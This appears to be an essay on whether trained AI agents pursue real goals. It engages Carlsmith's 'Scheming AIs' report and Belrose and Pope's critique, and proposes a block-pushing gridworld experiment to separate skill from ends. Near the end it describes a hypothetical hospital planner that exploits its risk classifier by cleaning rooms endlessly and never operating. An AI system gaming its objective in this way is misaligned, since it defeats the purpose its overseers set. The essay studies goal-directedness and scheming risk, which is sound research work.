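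They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal that is cleanly separate from the machinery for pursuing it. Such a network would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it became useful for another, and it could not take shortcuts that suit only one goal. This argument is weaker for in-context learners, because their goal changes from task to task, which makes reusable skills worth these disadvantages. In MetaBFM, the agent that infers rewards by regression, the list of reward weights works much like a replaceable goal.

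McDougall had already faced a view much like reductionism. As he describes it, the psychologist Robert Woodworth believed that every capacity is also a tendency to exercise itself, so it needs no separate impulse to set it going. McDougall asked what, in that case, determines which few of a person's countless capacities are active at any moment. His own answer was the person's current interest. A reductionist could answer that the situation determines it, because each response comes into play in circumstances like those where training rewarded it. Both answers work in familiar rooms, but at a novel obstacle the circumstances the reductionist relies on may not trigger any suitable response. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is a major open question which learned patterns take over in unfamiliar situations.

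Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* is the main target of their essay, describes a range of possibilities between these views. In a system with clean goal-directedness, one could replace the goal and the system would use the same knowledge, skills and planning to pursue the new one. Messy goal-directedness emerges from a mix of habits, impulses and desires, in which goals are hard to separate from skills. Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can often make a decent first attempt at an unfamiliar task by reasoning about what it requires, but they also reach for a cookie without deciding to when they walk past the jar.

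He associates messy goal-directedness with "sphex-ish" behaviour, which looks purposeful but fails when circumstances change slightly. The word comes from a well-known story about *Sphex*, a genus of solitary wasps. A wasp leaves her prey at the entrance to her nest while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a short distance, she drags it back and checks the nest again, and she may repeat this many times. One of McDougall's examples of purpose is also a solitary wasp, which drags a caterpillar over, under and around every obstacle on the way to her nest. The same wasp could behave in both ways, because she may have many ways to get past a stone but no way to deal with an experimenter who keeps moving her prey.

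### Why success may show little

A system can switch means without having an end. The headless frog's spinal cord, for example, could contain a backup reflex that moves the left foot when the right one fails to remove the acid. A gunsmith could likewise build a gun that fires its left barrel when the right one is empty, although Pflüger and Lewes were right that an ordinary gun does not do this.

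Meta-training can build backup responses into an agent. It probably did so for Rentschler and Roberts' agent, which was trained on changing maps. Such an agent might use dozens of routes to the same door, and all of them could come from responses it learned in training.

Taking a familiar detour is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing an end. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent with the end of reaching the door would take the detour 95% of the time, and an agent with only learned responses would take it 90% of the time. Seeing an agent take the detour then raises the odds that it has the end by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Repeating the test in a hundred similar rooms would not help much, because an agent that has learned the response will use it in nearly all of them.

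Seeing an agent reach the same result by different means also does not show which end it is pursuing. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a study by Langosco and colleagues (2023) of an agent trained on a video game. The coin in the game was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in a couple of percent of the training levels corrected this. While the coin stays at the edge, an agent heading for the edge looks the same as one heading for the coin, however skilfully it gets past obstacles.

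Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem using the example of a frog that eats flies. Where nearly every small black dot is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and one that aims at dots catch the same things. According to Belrose and Pope, Jerry Fodor assumed that there must be an exact answer to what the frog is aiming at. They reply that real goals are never that precise. Even if they are right, behaviour can rule out some answers. For example, if the frog ignores flies that don't look like dots, "it aims at flies" is a poor description.

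### Why failure may show little

An agent can fail at an unfamiliar obstacle and still have a goal, as people and animals often do. Someone who is locked out of their house and cannot pick the lock still wants to get in. Similarly, MetaBFM may have failed its unfamiliar manipulation tasks because it had never learned the movements they required.

Other failures are harder to explain by a lack of skill. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres had the skill to avoid the penalties, but avoiding them was apparently not its goal.

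An end that guides behaviour only where training supplied the means explains little beyond the training history, which is a good reply to anyone who excuses every failure as a lack of skill. Suppose one observer predicts that the agent will reach the door by any available means, and another predicts that it will do whatever earned the most reward in the most similar training rooms. If the agent takes familiar detours, both are right. But if it never uses a means that training did not teach it, the first observer has to add "by any means it practised in training". Applying that rule requires knowing what the agent practised, which is the same information the second observer uses. McDougall's account of animals risks explaining just as little. When he asks why an animal seeks a certain goal, he answers "Because it is his nature to do so."

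Shimi, Campolo and Collman point out in *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* that any behaviour maximises some utility function, for instance one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. So attributing a goal has to explain or predict the behaviour better than a mechanical description does. They describe how Orseau and colleagues formalised this comparison. For each path through a small simulated world, Orseau's team calculated the probability that it came from an agent with a goal or from a mechanical device, treating simpler explanations as more probable to begin with. Running in circles was classed as device-like, and going straight to a particular zone as agent-like.

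The dark-room agent goes straight to a particular cell, so it would probably count as agent-like on such a test. This kind of comparison can show that a goal summarises the behaviour well, but the result depends on which mechanical explanations it includes. Task inference also explains a direct walk to the door, and it predicts where the agent will fail.

Outsiders do not always know a model's training history, though. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, an outsider may predict its behaviour best by assuming that it is trying to win the game. A reductionist can accept this by treating that description as a summary, which is most useful to people who cannot see the details.

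### Can it push, and will it push to reach the door?

An experiment could test an agent's skill separately from its pursuit of an end by first checking whether it can use an unfamiliar means, then whether it uses that means for the old end. The training room could be a grid divided by a wall with two gaps. The agent sees the neighbouring cells and earns a reward when it reaches a hidden door. During some tasks, one gap closes or the door moves, so the agent learns to notice both changes and find its way by walking. The room also contains loose blocks that slide one cell when the agent walks into them, but no block ever stands in a gap during training, so pushing never helps.

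Before the main test, the tester checks whether the trained agent can learn to push a block. The agent starts with an empty context in rooms where pushing the block earns the reward and the door earns nothing. The reward should come several steps after the push, because in the main test the agent will still have to walk to the door after pushing the block. If the agent pushes more often from one episode to the next, it can learn to push. Since its weights don't change, the tester can then clear the context to restore the original agent, with no record of any reward for pushing. This is an advantage over work with animals, which remember their earlier trials.

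In the main test, the agent reaches the door through its usual gap for twenty episodes, and then that gap closes. In one version, a second gap is open, so the agent can take a detour of a kind it knows from training. In the other, a loose block fills the second gap. The two routes should be equally long, and the blocked gap should be well away from the straight line to the door, so that an agent that only presses towards the door never touches the block.

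Pushing the block would not be enough to show that the agent did so in order to reach the door. An agent that chooses at random among five actions has a one-in-five chance of pushing each time it stands in front of the block. After ten such occasions, the chance of at least one push is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The tester therefore needs a decoy, a second loose block that is just as easy to reach but stands in a niche with solid wall behind it. A restless agent would push both blocks about equally often. The useful measure is

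P(push the block in the gap) − P(push the decoy),

counted before any push has led to the door. Once one has, any agent that learns from rewards has a reason to do it again.

Finally, the tester moves the door to the agent's side of the wall and puts the block back in the gap. The agent has to know about the change, or further pushing might only show that it had not noticed. The tester can start one episode right beside the new door, so that the agent collects the reward there, and start the next from the usual place. If the agent goes on pushing, the behaviour has become a habit or an end in itself. In a similar test, psychologists teach rats to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive and see whether the rats still press the lever. Shimi and colleagues note that such research on habits and goals goes back more than fifty years, and that it treats habits as automatic and low-effort,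 and goal-directed action as slower and more flexible.

The table sets out what each mechanism predicts. Explicit search means planning ahead, as Son and colleagues' agents did.

| Stage | Task inference | General learning procedure | Explicit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing itself earns the reward | No reliable improvement | Improves after some chance successes | Improves once it discovers what earns the reward |
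| The other gap is open | Takes the familiar detour quickly | Finds the detour after some failures | Takes the detour as soon as it registers the closed gap |
| A block fills the other gap, and no push has led to the door yet | No preference between the blocks | No preference between the blocks | Prefers the block in the gap |
| A push has led to the door | No steady improvement | Pushes the block in the gap more and more | Keeps pushing it |
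| The door moves to the near side | Has no habit of pushing to give up | Pushes for a while longer, then stops | Stops as soon as it knows about the new door |

The agent's first pushes are the most informative evidence of whether it is using explicit search. Once a push has succeeded, a general procedure that learns very quickly could look like explicit search. Before then, such a procedure has no reason to prefer the block in the gap unless it involves planning or some other knowledge of what the push is for. An agent using explicit search should show that preference from the start, but only if its model of the room includes the fact that blocks move. Pushes were useless in training, so the agent may have made too few of them for its model to predict their results.

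### What the skill check adds

Suppose the tester thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent can learn to push. If it has both the skill and the end, it gets through the gap 80% of the time. If it has the end but not the skill, it never gets through. If it lacks the end, it gets through by accident 5% of the time, whether or not it has the skill.

| | Chance of success with the end | Chance of success without the end | Effect of a success on the odds that it has the end | Effect of a failure on those odds |
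|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill unknown | 20% | 5% | Multiplies them by 4 | Divides them by about 1.2 |
| Skill confirmed | 80% | 5% | Multiplies them by 16 | Divides them by 4.75 |

The numbers are again invented, but the pattern holds more generally. If the tester doesn't know whether the agent can push, they can learn almost nothing from a failure. The check makes both success and failure more informative.

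An agent that relies on task inference would probably fail the check, which would make its failure in the main test uninformative. The tester could retrain it with some extra tasks in which pushing a block earns the reward directly but never opens a route. The agent would then know how to push blocks, and only doing so to reach a door would be new. Success after this training would be less impressive, since the agent would be combining two practised behaviours, as in the key-and-door tasks in MiniGrid. But the tester could learn more from a failure, because the agent would have pushed blocks many times for a different reward.

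The check assumes that a skill learned for one reward is available for another, which may not be true of a messy system. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred loves the work. Bob would probably do the job worse despite his best efforts, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. Similarly, an agent's ability to push might depend on the reward for pushing. If it passed the check and then failed to push its way to the door, it might lack the end or be unable to use the skill to pursue it.

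As another control to help tell these apart, the tester could put something else behind the block, such as a coin that earns a reward, and see whether the agent pushes the block to get it. If it does, it can use pushing as a means, and its failure to push the block to reach the door is better evidence that the door was never its end. If it pushes for neither, it is more likely that the agent cannot use pushing as a means.

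### What realists and reductionists could still dispute

Suppose the agent passes every stage by preferring the block in the gap before any push has succeeded, leaving the decoy alone, and no longer pushing once it knows about the new door. A realist would say that a single inner goal explains why moving the door changed everything the agent did. A reductionist could say that the agent's dispositions are broader than its training required, and that "it pursues the door" summarises them well. The result would still challenge Belrose and Pope's claim that researchers can study an AI's goals through the behaviour in its training data, because that data contained no instance of pushing a block to reach a door.

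If the agent instead passed the check and pushed to get the coin but never to reach the door, the result would fit reductionism well. A realist could reply that the agent planned badly, or that its end was narrower than the tester thought, perhaps to reach the door on foot. Both sides should therefore write down what they take the end to be before the test begins, so that it can't be narrowed after each failure. They would disagree most about a mixed result, in which the agent pushes in some rooms but not in others that look just as easy. Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness describes this result best, and each side could claim that such a system supports its view.

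Looking inside the agent could narrow the gap. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system behaviourally goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps to predict what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if its internals separate into a goal and a process that pursues it. For example, a program may solve mazes with good rules of thumb or by systematic search. A commenter objects that two such programs would behave alike only in the mazes someone had tested. The objection is sound, and it is why unfamiliar obstacles are informative, but a tester can try only some of the possible mazes.

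Researchers could look for the part of the network's activity that represents the door's location, edit it to represent a different location, and watch what the agent does. If walking, detours and pushing all shifted towards the new location, that would be strong evidence of clean goal-directedness. If only the walking changed, the agent would seem to keep separate records of the door's location for different responses, which is closer to the reductionist picture.

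Belrose and Pope warn against assuming that a system pursues whatever looks like an objective inside it. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. As N grows, the planner increasingly selects plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as repeatedly cleaning the operating room and never operating. If all the plans were equally risky and the classifier's errors followed a bell curve, the best-looking of 10 plans would seem about 1.5 standard deviations safer than it was, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2. Although the system contains an explicit objective, describing it as minimising the risk of lawsuits would predict its behaviour poorly.

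The example shows that finding an objective in a network does not establish that it steers the agent. Changing the representation of the door tests whether it does. If the objective guided the agent's use of every means it had, including one that training never required, a realist would call it the agent's goal. A reductionist could accept the same facts and call it one cause of behaviour among many. The two would then predict the same actions in every room, so no further test with blocks and doors could settle their disagreement.
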